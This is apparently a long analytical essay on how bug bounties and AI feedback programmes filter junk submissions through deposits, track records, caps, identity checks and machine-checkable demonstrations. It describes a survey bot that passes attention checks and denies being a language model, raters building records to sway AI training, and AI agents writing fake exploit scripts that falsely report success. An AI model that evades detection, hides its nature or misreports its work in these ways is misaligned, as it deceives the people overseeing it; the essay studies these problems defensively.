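Appeals were cheaper under an earlier version of Code4rena's rules. A researcher paid $400 to appeal, but if the judge agreed with her, she got the money back and the project paid instead. For a $5,000 reward, an appeal was worthwhile if she had at least about a 7% chance of winning. Code4rena collected $400 whoever won, so the fee gave it no reason to favour either side. A project that had ignored a report for a week had to pay $1,000 if the researcher appealed, and either side could pay $1,200 for a final hearing before three judges.

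This protected researchers much better than the later terms, which let them appeal to independent judges only with the permission of the project whose verdict they were disputing.

### Cash, wallets and nerves

A deposit also filters people by how much money they have available. Levine pointed out that two dollars was a large part of a week's spending money for someone using an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, and that they probably had no bank account to buy a bond with. A $250 deposit is 125 times the two dollars in Levine's example.

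Appeals make this worse. Suppose a researcher can pay Sherlock $1,000 to appeal, with a 50% chance of winning a $5,000 reward and recovering her $250 deposit. She would gain $1,625 on average. But if she weighs gains and losses in proportion to her savings, she will appeal only if she has more than about $1,300. With $1,200, she could pay the fee but would accept the verdict instead. Clients can usually afford to appeal, so the fee mainly disadvantages researchers.

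The payment method will also put some people off. Code4rena accepted deposits only through its own website, in one cryptocurrency on one network, and researchers needed a second cryptocurrency for the transaction charge. That was a small inconvenience for people who look for flaws in cryptocurrency software, but someone who has just seen a chatbot give dangerous medical advice may not have a digital wallet. To report it under the same rules, they would have to open an account with an exchange, prove their identity and buy both currencies, and none of these steps is related to whether the report is right.

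## Track records and submission limits

A contributor who can't afford a $250 deposit may still have a reputation to lose. Platforms such as HackerOne record how each person's past reports turned out, and many programmes use this record to decide whose new reports to accept. A rejected report therefore lowers the sender's standing and reduces what they can earn later.

For a regular contributor, a track record works much like a deposit. Suppose a researcher expects to earn $5,000 over the next year from programmes that require a good record, and one more rejection would raise her chance of losing access to them by five percentage points. A rejection then costs her $250 on average, so it deters her as much as losing a $250 deposit would. Unlike a deposit, her record requires no cash up front and leaves the programme no money to keep when it rejects a submission.

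Someone who is happy to abandon a new account loses nothing by getting a bad record on it. A good record is worth most to people who expect to send many more valid reports, and they are the people a programme least needs to deter. So a platform also has to limit submissions from people who have no record.

Pride in the record itself seems to be a weak motive. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, surveyed 159 bug hunters and found that earning a reputation was one of their least important motives, well behind money and learning. Most respondents probably had a published finding, so the survey may not describe people who send careless reports. Oyama and colleagues cite an estimate that larger bounties bring in few extra reports, and infer that reputation is what matters. But people who respond weakly to money could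 just as well be motivated by learning.

### How HackerOne keeps score

HackerOne adds or subtracts points when a programme closes a report. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a real flaw earns 7 points, an informative report earns none, a report that is not applicable loses 5 and spam loses 10. A researcher's Signal is their average points per report, so it can range from −10 to 7. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* says that researchers get a Signal only after more than three closed reports, and that the average excludes duplicates, informative reports and reports closed by their senders.

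Each programme can require a minimum Signal between −1 and 7, or none at all. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, only the past 365 days count towards a researcher's Signal. The default minimum is 0, and HackerOne used to call a minimum of 1 "strict". The points imply how accurate a researcher must be to reach each level of Signal.

| Minimum Signal | Valid share needed if the rest are not applicable | Valid share needed if the rest are spam | Valid reports needed to offset one that is not applicable |
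|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 53% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 42% | 59% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 65% | 1 |
| 3 | 67% | 76% | 2 |
| 5 | 83% | 88% | 5 |

These shares leave out informative reports and duplicates, so they are less demanding than they look beside the 15 or 16% of reports that curl confirms. Someone with one valid report, one that was not applicable and fifty informative ones has a Signal of 1. Those fifty reports still take up reviewers' time, and at Elastic such reports are a large part of the work. Ignoring duplicates is easier to defend, since researchers usually can't foresee them.

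A good record also gives a researcher room to be careless. A researcher with 20 valid reports in the past year can have another 20 rejected as not applicable and still have a Signal of 1. Under a deposit system, she would have lost her deposit on each rejected report. The rejections do lower her reputation, the running total of her points, which affects whether she is invited to private programmes.

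### Three trial reports

People below a programme's minimum Signal, including newcomers who have none yet, can usually still send a few reports. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, each person has three trial reports, shared among all the programmes whose minimum they don't meet. If a programme accepts any of their reports as a real flaw, they get all three back. If a trial report duplicates a real but undisclosed flaw, they get one back. Otherwise, for up to 90 days after sending the third, they can report only to programmes with no minimum or one they meet.

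Suppose a newcomer wants to report flaws to a programme with a minimum of 1 and waits for each verdict before sending her next report.

| Report | Verdict | Points | Total | Trial reports left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Not applicable | −5 | −5 | 2 |
| Second | Real flaw | +7 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | Not applicable | −5 | −3 | 2 |
| Fourth | Real flaw | +7 | 4 | 3 |

HackerOne can now calculate her Signal, which is 4 points divided by 4 reports, or 1. She qualifies and no longer needs trial reports for this programme. If the fourth report had also been marked not applicable, her Signal would be −2, and she would need two valid reports in a row to qualify.

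She would have had to stop if her first three reports had all failed. This would happen to fewer than 1% of newcomers whose reports each have an 80% chance of being valid, but to 34% of those with a 30% chance and 97% of those with a 1% chance. Someone who never succeeds can send only about a dozen reports a year to programmes that have a minimum, however many reports of nonexistent flaws his software can generate.

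The limit also suits people who come across a single flaw by chance, since they can report it without paying anything. It is harder on a newcomer who finds several flaws at once. The pause begins when she sends her third report, so even if all three are valid, she can't send a fourth until a reviewer has accepted one of them, which takes longer when the queue is long.

Some programmes allow no trial reports. The team behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript code outside web browsers, received over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than it could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* announced a minimum Signal of 1. On 19 February 2026, the team also stopped accepting HackerOne reports from newcomers without a Signal. They can still report a flaw, but have to contact the team through a chat group first.

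### The effect on noise

There is little evidence of how much the minimums reduce bad reports. HackerOne introduced them in 2016. Laszka and colleagues wrote that 54% of reports had been invalid before HackerOne began tackling the problem, and that the minimums, together with limits on how often people could report, had reduced this to about 25%. But according to the source they cite, HackerOne's announcement of the new rules (*Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*), earlier measures such as reputation scores had already halved the share to 28% before the rules took effect. If all these figures are right, the new rules account for only about three percentage points of the fall.

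According to the announcement, half of the invalid reports came from 10% of hackers. If HackerOne had used a minimum to shut out all of these people, and none of them had ever sent a valid report, the invalid share would have fallen from 28% to about 16%. The other half came from the remaining 90%, many of whom presumably sent only one or two invalid reports each, too few for HackerOne to identify them from their records in time.

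### Better pay for a good record

GitHub combined a minimum Signal with higher rewards for researchers with a proven record. Since 27 July 2026, its public programme has paid a fixed amount for each severity level, and an invitation-only "VIP" programme has paid three to four times as much. Researchers qualify for an invitation by reporting enough flaws at any one severity level.

| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify |
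|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub did not publish its minimum Signal when it announced the changes. It said people below the minimum would get up to four initial submissions, although HackerOne's current rules allow three.

For a researcher who plans to stay, the first few reports are worth more than their rewards. If she expects to find ten medium-severity flaws after qualifying, the invitation is worth an extra $55,000 to her, so each of the four medium-severity findings that earn it is worth $13,750 on top of its $2,000 reward. A speculator whose reports have a 1% chance of acceptance would need to submit about 400 to get four accepted, which would take more than thirty years at a dozen a year.

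Someone who reports one minor flaw gets only $250. That may be enough, since Wang and colleagues found that people who come across flaws by chance respond little to higher pay. GitHub's announcement explains how researchers earn a VIP invitation but doesn't mention how they could lose their place. If they keep it regardless of what they submit, the scheme rewards past care, but they risk nothing by sending careless reports later.

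Since July 2023, Sherlock has withheld payouts from researchers who fall below a minimum number and a minimum share of valid reports, according to Oyama and colleagues. Newcomers can still submit findings, but they risk not being paid for them.

Sherlock's rule covers the whole life of an account, so a bad start is hard to repair. If the minimum share of valid reports were 20%, someone with 10 valid reports out of 100 would need 13 more valid ones in a row to reach it. On HackerOne, the old reports would stop counting towards the minimum after a year. A lifetime rule gives people with poor records a stronger reason to open new accounts.

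### Caps on each researcher

In August 2026, Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026). Apple has not disclosed the limit, according to *Apple Caps Bug Bounty Program After AI Floods It With Fake Bugs* (Mitchell, 2026), a second-hand account of Financial Times reporting.

The effect of a cap on open reports depends on how fast reviewers work. If Apple allowed five open reports and took 30 days to close each one, a researcher could send about 60 a year. If it took 90 days, the limit would be about 20. The cap automatically tightens as the queue grows, which protects reviewers but puts the burden of delays on researchers.

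A cap on open reports encourages people to choose carefully. Someone who has found twenty possible flaws and can have only five reports open will probably send the most promising ones first. But the same limit applies to a careful researcher who has found twenty real flaws, and the remaining flaws may go unfixed until Apple closes some of the researcher's reports. Mitchell quotes a Reddit user who complained that caps punish people who find several bugs in one audit.

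Other platforms cap only some contributors. Bugcrowd limits how many reports an account with a poor record can have under review. Oyama and colleagues report that Immunefi allows newly registered researchers one report every 24 hours until they earn their first reward. A researcher who never earns one could therefore send Immunefi 365 reports a year, about thirty times as many as HackerOne's trial limit allows.

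In the simulation by Laszka and colleagues, a cap on submissions was the hardest policy to get right. When all the hackers were equally good at checking their findings, the best cap improved the programme's outcome by 55%. But the benefit fell rapidly if the cap was a little too tight or too loose, and a badly chosen cap left the programme worse off than having no policy. Hackers in the model check their findings to avoid wasting submissions, but have no reason to look for more flaws once they have enough real ones to fill the cap.

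### What a strict minimum costs

In the same simulation, a minimum share of valid reports was much easier to set. The programme did best when hackers had to keep 74% of their reports valid, and the benefit hardly fell at higher minimums. If all the invalid reports were closed as Not Applicable, 74% would correspond to a Signal of about 3.9. HackerOne describes any minimum Signal above 3 as very restrictive.

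Strictness does so little harm in the model because hackers can always comply by checking more of their findings. If q is the share of findings that are real and a is the required share of valid reports, a hacker must check this share of the findings:

(a − q) / (a(1 − q))

Suppose 20 of a hacker's 100 findings are real. The hacker must check 65 of the 100 to reach a Signal of 0, 75 to reach 1, and about 88 to reach 3. Checking removes only false findings, so all 20 real ones still reach the programme. But it adds to the time needed to report each real flaw, so hackers spend less time looking for flaws. Laszka and colleagues warn that strict policies therefore reduce valid reports as well as invalid ones.

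Having to meet the same minimum is hardest on people who check slowly. In the version of the simulation with two kinds of hackers, one kind takes eight times as long as the other to check the same number of findings, but both must meet the same minimum, so charging for each invalid report worked better in that version.

The model has no newcomers, and its reviewers are always right. Real records are short at first, so luck matters. This table shows how likely two people are to meet a minimum after four reports, if every invalid report is marked not applicable and neither person has to pause.

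| Minimum Signal | Contributor with an 80% valid rate | Contributor with a 30% valid rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 97% | 35% |
| 3 | 82% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.8% |

A minimum of 3 keeps out most of the less accurate contributors, but also nearly one in five of the accurate ones. After twenty reports, about 91% of the accurate contributors would meet it, but some would have given up by then. A minimum of 1 therefore suits a programme that wants new people, while 3 or more mainly suits one that already has enough good researchers.

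Oyama and colleagues' model covers another loss, the flaws that criminals find first because fewer researchers are looking. It applies to rules that burden established researchers, such as Sherlock's payout minimum, rather than to those that affect only newcomers. In the model, the programme pays for breaches, bounties and triage, and triage costs rise with researchers' total search effort.

In the main example, raising the participation cost makes the programme about 1.2 units worse off if triage is free, compared with total costs of 13.1. The harm shrinks as triage becomes more burdensome and disappears at a burden of about 0.21. At a burden of 0.4, the programme saves about 1.1 units out of 16.8. These units have no equivalent in dollars, so a real programme can't tell from these figures whether raising the participation cost would help or harm it. The break-even burden also depends heavily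 on the damage a breach would do, and rises to 0.85 if that damage is 100 units instead of 30.

Besides leaving out low-quality reports, the model has a second weakness that Oyama and colleagues point out, which is that it assumes researchers and criminals are looking for the same flaws. In data from the research organisation RAND, the chance that someone else had found the same flaw was below 1% after 90 days and about 40% after fourteen years. If the two groups mostly find different flaws, losing some researchers helps criminals less than the model implies.

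A programme would struggle to settle this from its own records. Oyama and colleagues calculate that, in their example, it could detect the fall in valid reports after about 13 reports but would need about 112 breaches to detect the rise in successful attacks.

### When a new name is free

A bad record deters people only if they can't escape it. Bugcrowd found that many of its poor submissions came from new or rotating accounts, and that some people used several accounts to get around penalties. It also saw attempts to use reviewers' verdicts to train AI systems. Even a rejection is useful to someone doing that, so they may keep sending reports that have no chance of earning a reward.

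Friedman and Resnick showed that a community with free accounts can still sustain cooperation if newcomers put up with poor treatment. In their model, members of a large population meet at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. The poor treatment must cancel out what a member gains by cheating and then starting again under a new name. If cheating brings in $100, a newcomer must expect to be at least $100 worse off than an established member. Honest newcomers suffer the same loss because nobody can distinguish them from cheats with new names.

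This distrust is a participation cost even in a community that charges no fee. Friedman and Resnick prove that if people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than this distrust does, as long as new names are free. Apart from an entry fee, the solution is to give each person a free name that they cannot replace.

HackerOne's trial reports put newcomers at a disadvantage in this way, but the limit works only if accounts are scarce. One person with 100 free accounts would have 300 trial reports. (Using many accounts to pass as many people is called a Sybil attack.) If each new account cost $30 to set up, that would add $10 to the cost of each of its three trial reports. With a $1,000 reward and $2 of effort per report, the speculator's break-even chance of acceptance would rise from 0.2% to only 1.2%.

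HackerOne now requires people to prove their identity before they can report flaws to programmes that pay. Baran, of Cyber Security News, notes that people already had to pass checks to receive payments, and that the new rule extends these checks to submitting reports. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, each person can verify only one profile and must renew the check every year. Programmes can't see whether someone has passed it. Researchers can therefore keep their names from the programmes they report to, but they can't easily start again with a new profile. This comes close to Friedman and Resnick's idea of a free but irreplaceable pseudonym.

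The check takes a few minutes, although approval can take three days. Most people can complete it with little effort, but some can't complete it at all. HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose identity documents its verification company doesn't support, and anyone under 18 has to ask for another method. People who haven't passed the check can still report flaws to programmes that don't offer rewards.

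Identity checks also make mistaken penalties harder to escape. Bugcrowd introduced its own checks in May 2026, alongside bans for accounts that send ten or more invalid reports. Taken literally, that rule would ban a researcher after about 50 reports even if 40 of them were valid. HackerOne, which averages report scores, would give her a Signal of 4.6 if her invalid reports were marked "not applicable". She could previously have opened another account after a ban, but with identity checks she may lose access permanently.

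### Good records in the wrong hands

An identity check shows who set up an account, but not who is using it a month later. HackerOne threatens to permanently ban anyone who gets someone else to complete the check, but a researcher could pass it honestly and then sell the account.

Speculators would not pay much for an account with a good track record. Suppose an account with 20 recent valid reports can add 20 that are not applicable and still meet a minimum Signal of 1. If each of the buyer's reports takes $2 of effort and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, he can expect a net gain of $160 from those 20. Few active researchers would sell their accounts for that, though someone who has stopped looking for flaws might.

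An attacker who expects to gain $10,000 from one trusted submission could pay far more. He could also build a good record himself by doing honest work first. Someone who wanted to influence an AI model's training could complete 200 careful ratings in under seven hours, at two minutes each, and his record would look like any other careful rater's.

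## Effort requirements

A programme can ask for work with each submission, such as a demonstration of the flaw or a written reason for a rating. Unlike a track record, which takes many submissions to build, this requirement applies from the first submission. It also doesn't exclude people who are short of money.

Some of the effort required of contributors is useful to the programme, and some only deters people. A proof of concept shows reviewers what to test, and a developer can learn from a written reason why a rater preferred one answer. A long form or a waiting period does little except reduce submissions. A compulsory account also mostly deters people, although it lets the programme start keeping a record.

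Requiring useful work also makes the remaining submissions quicker to review. In the earlier example, a $4,000 report took four hours to check and was worth reading if it had at least a 10% chance of being valid. If a proof of concept cuts the checking to one hour, that threshold falls to 2.5%. A form that takes the contributor just as long to complete leaves the threshold at 10%, because it doesn't shorten the checking.

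An effort requirement filters contributors better when the work is useful, such as demonstrating the reported flaw, than when it is only a form to fill in. A researcher who has checked a flaw has usually triggered it at least once, so she needs little extra time to write up a demonstration. Someone who hasn't checked must do so first, and nobody can honestly demonstrate a flaw that doesn't exist. A form takes the same time to fill in whether or not the flaw is real.

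Waiting periods are probably the weakest of these requirements. If a programme held every report for a week before accepting it, someone with 100 machine-written reports could wait for all of them at once, and the real flaws would stay unfixed for another week.

### Water treatment and bed nets

The best field evidence on small burdens comes from public health. Health programmes often give away products that some people accept but never use, and they want to screen out those people without losing the users.

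In *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism*, Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) tested an effort requirement in western Kenya. The participants were 1,118 parents of young children, according to IPA's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*. The trial compared offering a chlorine solution for treating drinking water at a subsidised price, delivering it free, and giving households free vouchers that they had to exchange for it every month.

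The vouchers screened out 88% of the households that would have accepted free chlorine without using it, but few of those that would have used it, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials. Suppose 1,000 households would accept free chlorine and 400 of them would use it. If vouchers removed 88% of the other 600 and none of the users, 472 households would collect chlorine and 85% of them would use it, compared with 40% without vouchers. J-PAL's *Scaling up coupons for safe water treatment in Kenya* mentions similar results from later work in Kenya and Malawi, and describes a plan to test coupons within Kenya's government health system.

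This worked because a household that doesn't treat its water gains almost nothing from another bottle, so it has little reason to make even a short trip. The trip is an ordeal of the kind Nichols and Zeckhauser described. The closest equivalent in AI feedback is an unpaid user who clicks a rating button without much thought and wouldn't bother if it took 30 seconds. A speculator wants the bounty as much as an honest researcher does, so a small effort is less likely to deter him.

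Two other trials tested whether charging a price selects likely users, and their results conflict. In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water treatment product door to door in Zambia, offering households different prices and then giving some buyers a surprise discount. The offered price affects who buys, so comparing buyers who accepted the same offer but paid different amounts shows whether paying more increases use.

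J-PAL reports that when the offered price was 10% higher, use among buyers was 4% higher on average, so the price screened out some people who wouldn't have used the product. There was no evidence that it screened out poorer or less educated households. Total use still fell as the price rose, because higher use among buyers only partly made up for the lost buyers.

*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) used the same two-stage design for mosquito nets in Kenya. (Jessica Cohen, an economist, is not the Cohen who proposed deposits for bug reports.) Sixteen prenatal clinics offered nets to pregnant women at one of four prices between zero and 60 cents, and four more clinics were the control group. A few months later, researchers visited some of the women at home to see whether they were using the nets.

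Uptake was 60 percentage points lower at 60 cents than when the nets were free. Cohen and Dupas estimate that of every 100 women who would take a free net, only 25 would buy one at the usual Kenyan price of 75 cents. Women who paid were no more likely to use their nets than women who got them free. They were also no more anaemic, which would have suggested greater need. The price therefore reduced the number of users without improving the selection.

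The trials' results may differ partly because so few women bought nets at the higher prices that Cohen and Dupas could have missed a modest effect on use. People's reasons for refusing to buy probably also differed between the trials. Cohen and Dupas suspect that many of the Kenyan women wanted a net but lacked the cash or savings to buy one. A price selects well only if people refuse because they don't care about the product, rather than because they can't afford it. Vouchers don't exclude people who are short of money, although they take up people's time.

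Neither trial found that paying more made people use the product more. A programme therefore shouldn't expect a fee to make contributors take the task more seriously once they have paid, and any benefit has to come from the feedback that people decide not to send.

### Wikis that began to require accounts

The most relevant evidence about online contributions comes from Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*. They studied 136 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, on a hosting service then called Wikia. Each wiki had let anyone edit, then suddenly began requiring an account. Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after, allowing for each wiki's existing trend. They counted an edit as bad if another user completely undid it. The table shows their estimates for a typical wiki.

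| Per week | Account optional | Account required | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that others undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| People editing for the first time with an account | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The share of edits that others kept rose from about 93% to 98%, so the wikis' confirmed rate improved. But the wikis lost 208 good edits a week to avoid 34 bad ones, about six good edits for each bad one. Undoing vandalism counts as a good edit, so up to about 34 of the lost edits may have been reverts that were no longer needed, which leaves a loss of at least 174 a week.

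Creating an account takes a minute or two, but many of the lost edits were probably not worth that much time to the people who would have made them. Someone who notices a missing comma will fix it if that takes five seconds.

People who already had accounts also edited less, although the new rule only required them to log in. Their good edits fell by about 37%. Hill and Shaw think edits by casual contributors prompt established members to make further improvements. This effect should be weaker in a bug bounty or a rating project, where contributors don't usually see each other's work.

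The study has no control group, and the wikis' administrators chose when to make the change. If some of them acted during a burst of vandalism, the number of bad edits might have fallen anyway. Results also varied across wikis, with good edits falling on 86 and rising on 50.

An account requirement did badly here mainly because there were few bad edits to prevent. If a similar burden had the same proportional effects on a project like curl in 2025, where about 5% of reports were valid, most of the reports it deterred would be invalid.

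| | Typical wiki, per week | Project with 100 reports, 5 valid |
|---|---|---|
| Bad contributions removed | 34 | 73 |
| Good contributions lost | 208 | 1.7 |
| Bad removed for each good one lost | 0.16 | 43 |
| Confirmed rate before and after | 93% to 98% | 5% to 13% |

At four hours per report, the project would save about 176 hours for each valid report it lost. The real proportions would surely differ, since people expecting a bounty will tolerate more trouble than people correcting punctuation on a wiki. But a programme should know how many of its submissions are bad before it adds a burden. A developer whose users mostly send honest ratings is in the same position as the wikis.

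### When polished text costs nothing

Writing used to take effort, so programmes didn't have to impose a burden deliberately. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much information writing carried and what happened when language models took over the writing. Their sample contained about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024 on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs with a short proposal, much like a cover letter.

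A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer had read the job description and tailored the proposal to it. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between opening the job description and applying, which averaged only a minute and a half before ChatGPT appeared.

In that earlier period, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and better tailoring predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers didn't significantly value good grammar, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills in themselves. These were weak evidence of effort because a worker could reuse the same text in every application.

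In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically. By 2024, the proposals it wrote had an average score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and were about 75% longer. Among these proposals, the ones workers spent more time on scored lower. Across all proposals, the score no longer predicted who would do the job well, and employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in score at $15, down from $26.

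Workers who spent longer on their applications still tended to do better work after ChatGPT's release, but employers could no longer recognise them from what they wrote. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent twice as long on an application were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with five stars, after adjusting for their bid, reputation and other differences. In 2024, the figure was about 3.2 points.

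Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real employers still paid some attention to proposals. Employers as a group lost little in the simulation because wages fell by 5%. A bug bounty with fixed rewards wouldn't get this saving.

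The study also gives programmes reason to be cautious about relying on track records instead. Everything else employers could observe about the workers, including their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability. Most of the workers had never won a job on the platform, so employers had little record to judge them by.

*Labor market signals* (2026), which describes two field experiments with cover letters, reports that language models helped weak applicants write better letters but didn't get applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard passages, which matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

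Programmes that receive flaw reports should therefore ignore length and polish, and may want to discourage them. In new rules for its bug bounty, GitHub asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. It says long background passages and AI-generated filler slow its reviewers down by making the finding harder to locate.

### Software that passes attention checks

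If the text of feedback no longer shows whether contributors made an effort, a programme could monitor their behaviour. Online surveys have long done this with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Rating work uses similar checks called gold questions, which are tasks with known answers hidden among the real ones.

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes surveys by itself. It uses a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini, now well behind the best models) with a prompt of about 500 words. The program gives itself an age, income and education, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. It also waits for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse as a person would, and types its answers one key at a time with occasional mistakes and corrections.

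Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. Some researchers try to detect software with tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting part of the US Constitution. The program declined to attempt 97.7% of these. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

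A programme can't safely treat time on the page or typing behaviour as evidence of effort. This matters most when a few answers can change a result. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, between 10 and 52 biased answers would have changed which candidate led.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a check is much easier than going undetected on a survey platform. Companies such as Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, keep long-term records of each person and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. A program would need to obtain an account and build a believable history without being noticed. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from checking the results. They disclose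 that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

Their main objection, that Westwood tested the attention checks and not the platforms, is fair. He accepts that an attacker would also need accounts and would have to be selected for the survey. But this means the accounts provide the protection, and the attention checks add very little against software like his.

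Requiring an account doesn't stop a verified person from copying answers from a chatbot. In a 2024 survey that Westwood cites, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the question.

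The same problem affects written reasons for ratings. Suppose a developer pays 50 cents for each comparison of two answers, and a careful rater needs two minutes to read them and another two to explain her choice. She earns $7.50 an hour. Before chatbots, a rater who skimmed the answers and made up a believable reason in two minutes earned $15 an hour. With a chatbot, he might need only 20 seconds and earn $90 an hour.

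Requiring a written explanation still has some effect, because without it a low-effort rater could click at random every five seconds and earn $360 an hour. But it also cuts a careful rater's pay from $15 an hour to $7.50, unless the developer pays more for the extra work. The explanations are useful to the developer if they describe what a person actually thought. If a chatbot wrote them, the developer could have generated them itself for much less than 50 cents each.

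### Demonstrations that a machine can run

Requiring something that either works or doesn't is a better response to text that takes little effort to produce. In 2026 several large bug bounties began requiring a working demonstration. GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if it describes what an attacker might do without showing it. Researchers can use any AI tools they like, but they must check the results before submitting them.

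According to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), a Firefox bug report must include a simple, reproducible test case to earn a reward. Mozilla suggests using a version of Firefox built with Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. People can still submit reports without credible evidence, but Mozilla gives them a much lower priority. This suits someone who has noticed a strange crash but lacks the skill to investigate it and isn't seeking a reward.

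AddressSanitizer is useful here because it automates much of the checking. A programme could install the affected software on an isolated computer, run the contributor's test case and see whether AddressSanitizer reports an error. A person would review only the submissions that produced one.

Suppose 100 reports arrive, 10 of them valid, and each takes four hours to review. If the automatic test rejects 80 of the 90 invalid reports and one valid one, perhaps because the flaw appears only on unusual hardware, reviewers will spend 76 hours on the remaining 19 reports instead of 400 hours on all 100. This saves 324 hours and misses one flaw, a better trade-off than the small deposit offered in the first section's hypothetical programme.

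Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, provide a way to work out who pays for the checking. They separate the cost of generating possible flaws from the cost of validating them, showing their impact, preparing fixes and getting those fixes released. In their model, a finding's cost includes validating all the false candidates that came with it:

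cost per validated finding = (generation cost + validation cost) / (number of candidates × share that are real)

Suppose an AI tool produces 100 candidate flaws at $2 each, validating each one takes an hour at $75, and ten are real. The total cost is $7,700, or $770 per real flaw, of which $20 is for generating candidates and $750 is for validating them. If a programme accepts unchecked reports, it bears the validation cost itself. If it requires a working demonstration, contributors bear that cost, and with a $1,000 bounty they make a profit only if more than 7.7% of their candidates are real.

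Pesoli and colleagues point out that AI is making demonstrations cheaper too. If an AI agent could test each candidate for $5, a real flaw would cost $70 to find and validate, and contributors could profit from a tool that was right only 0.7% of the time. The requirement would deter hardly anyone, but reviewers would still benefit because candidates that failed the test would never reach them.

The main advantage of requiring a result that a machine can check, such as a working demonstration of a flaw, is that it provides evidence the flaw exists even if it took little effort to produce. A long form filters contributors only through the effort of filling it in, so it stops working as a filter when that becomes easy.

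Some real flaws are hard to test in this way. A script can show that a customer can claim the same refund twice, but running it can't establish that the shop didn't intend this. GitHub also receives many accurate reports of behaviour that it doesn't consider a flaw, such as an AI tool following malicious instructions in a file that the user chose to give it. The demonstration works, but a reviewer still has to explain why the report is out of scope.

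Programmes increasingly use AI for the first reading as well. HackerOne says its AI agents are accurate, but they mostly handle clear-cut cases, so its figures don't show how well they would judge a plausible but false report. Contributors can run a similar model on their own reports and rewrite them until they pass. This teaches people to write convincing reports if the programme's model only reads the text, but changing the wording doesn't help if the model has to run a demonstration.

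### False demonstrations and real backlogs

A contributor can also fake a demonstration. The script might print a success message whether or not the attack worked, or switch off a protection that a real attacker would face. Some contributors submit a fake without realising it, because an AI agent wrote the script and reported that it worked. The reviewer therefore has to read the code as well as the report.

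Fabricated demonstrations can cancel out the benefit of requiring a demonstration, because they take reviewers longer to rule out. If reviewers need an hour to rule out an ordinary false report and three hours for one with a fabricated demonstration, the requirement saves them time only if it removes more than two thirds of the false reports. The Firedancer contest required runnable proofs of concept, and about 70% of its reports were still invalid.

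Programmes can make fabrication harder by supplying the test system. For example, they could put a random password on a server where only someone who had broken in could read it, and require contributors to include it in their report. Nobody could guess the password or fake it by printing a message, so software could reject false claims immediately. This works for attacks that steal data or take control of a system, but less well for subtler flaws. Building a realistic server also takes work.

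Google and GitHub both asked for stronger proof in 2026 but still cut back their programmes afterwards. In *Google stopped paying for tails*, Martin (2026), who writes for the security tools company Xint, concludes from this that requiring proof won't solve the problem, because it doesn't address the growing number of real flaws. This fits curl, whose reports had improved greatly by June. Stenberg then announced that the project would take no security reports in July because the team needed a rest.

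Google's case is weaker evidence because Google mainly complained about invalid reports. Its stronger rules had also applied only to some reward levels, so people could still send unproven reports for the others. The freeze doesn't show what would have happened if Google had required proof from everyone.

HackerOne's own figures, which Martin cites, suggest that fixing flaws has become a serious bottleneck. In the year to March 2026, submissions rose by about 76%, and the backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew 21-fold. HackerOne also says its clients fixed individual flaws about 80% faster but closed 46% fewer a month. Those figures are hard to reconcile, unless the clients mainly fixed the easiest flaws and left the rest. In March, HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty, saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had changed.

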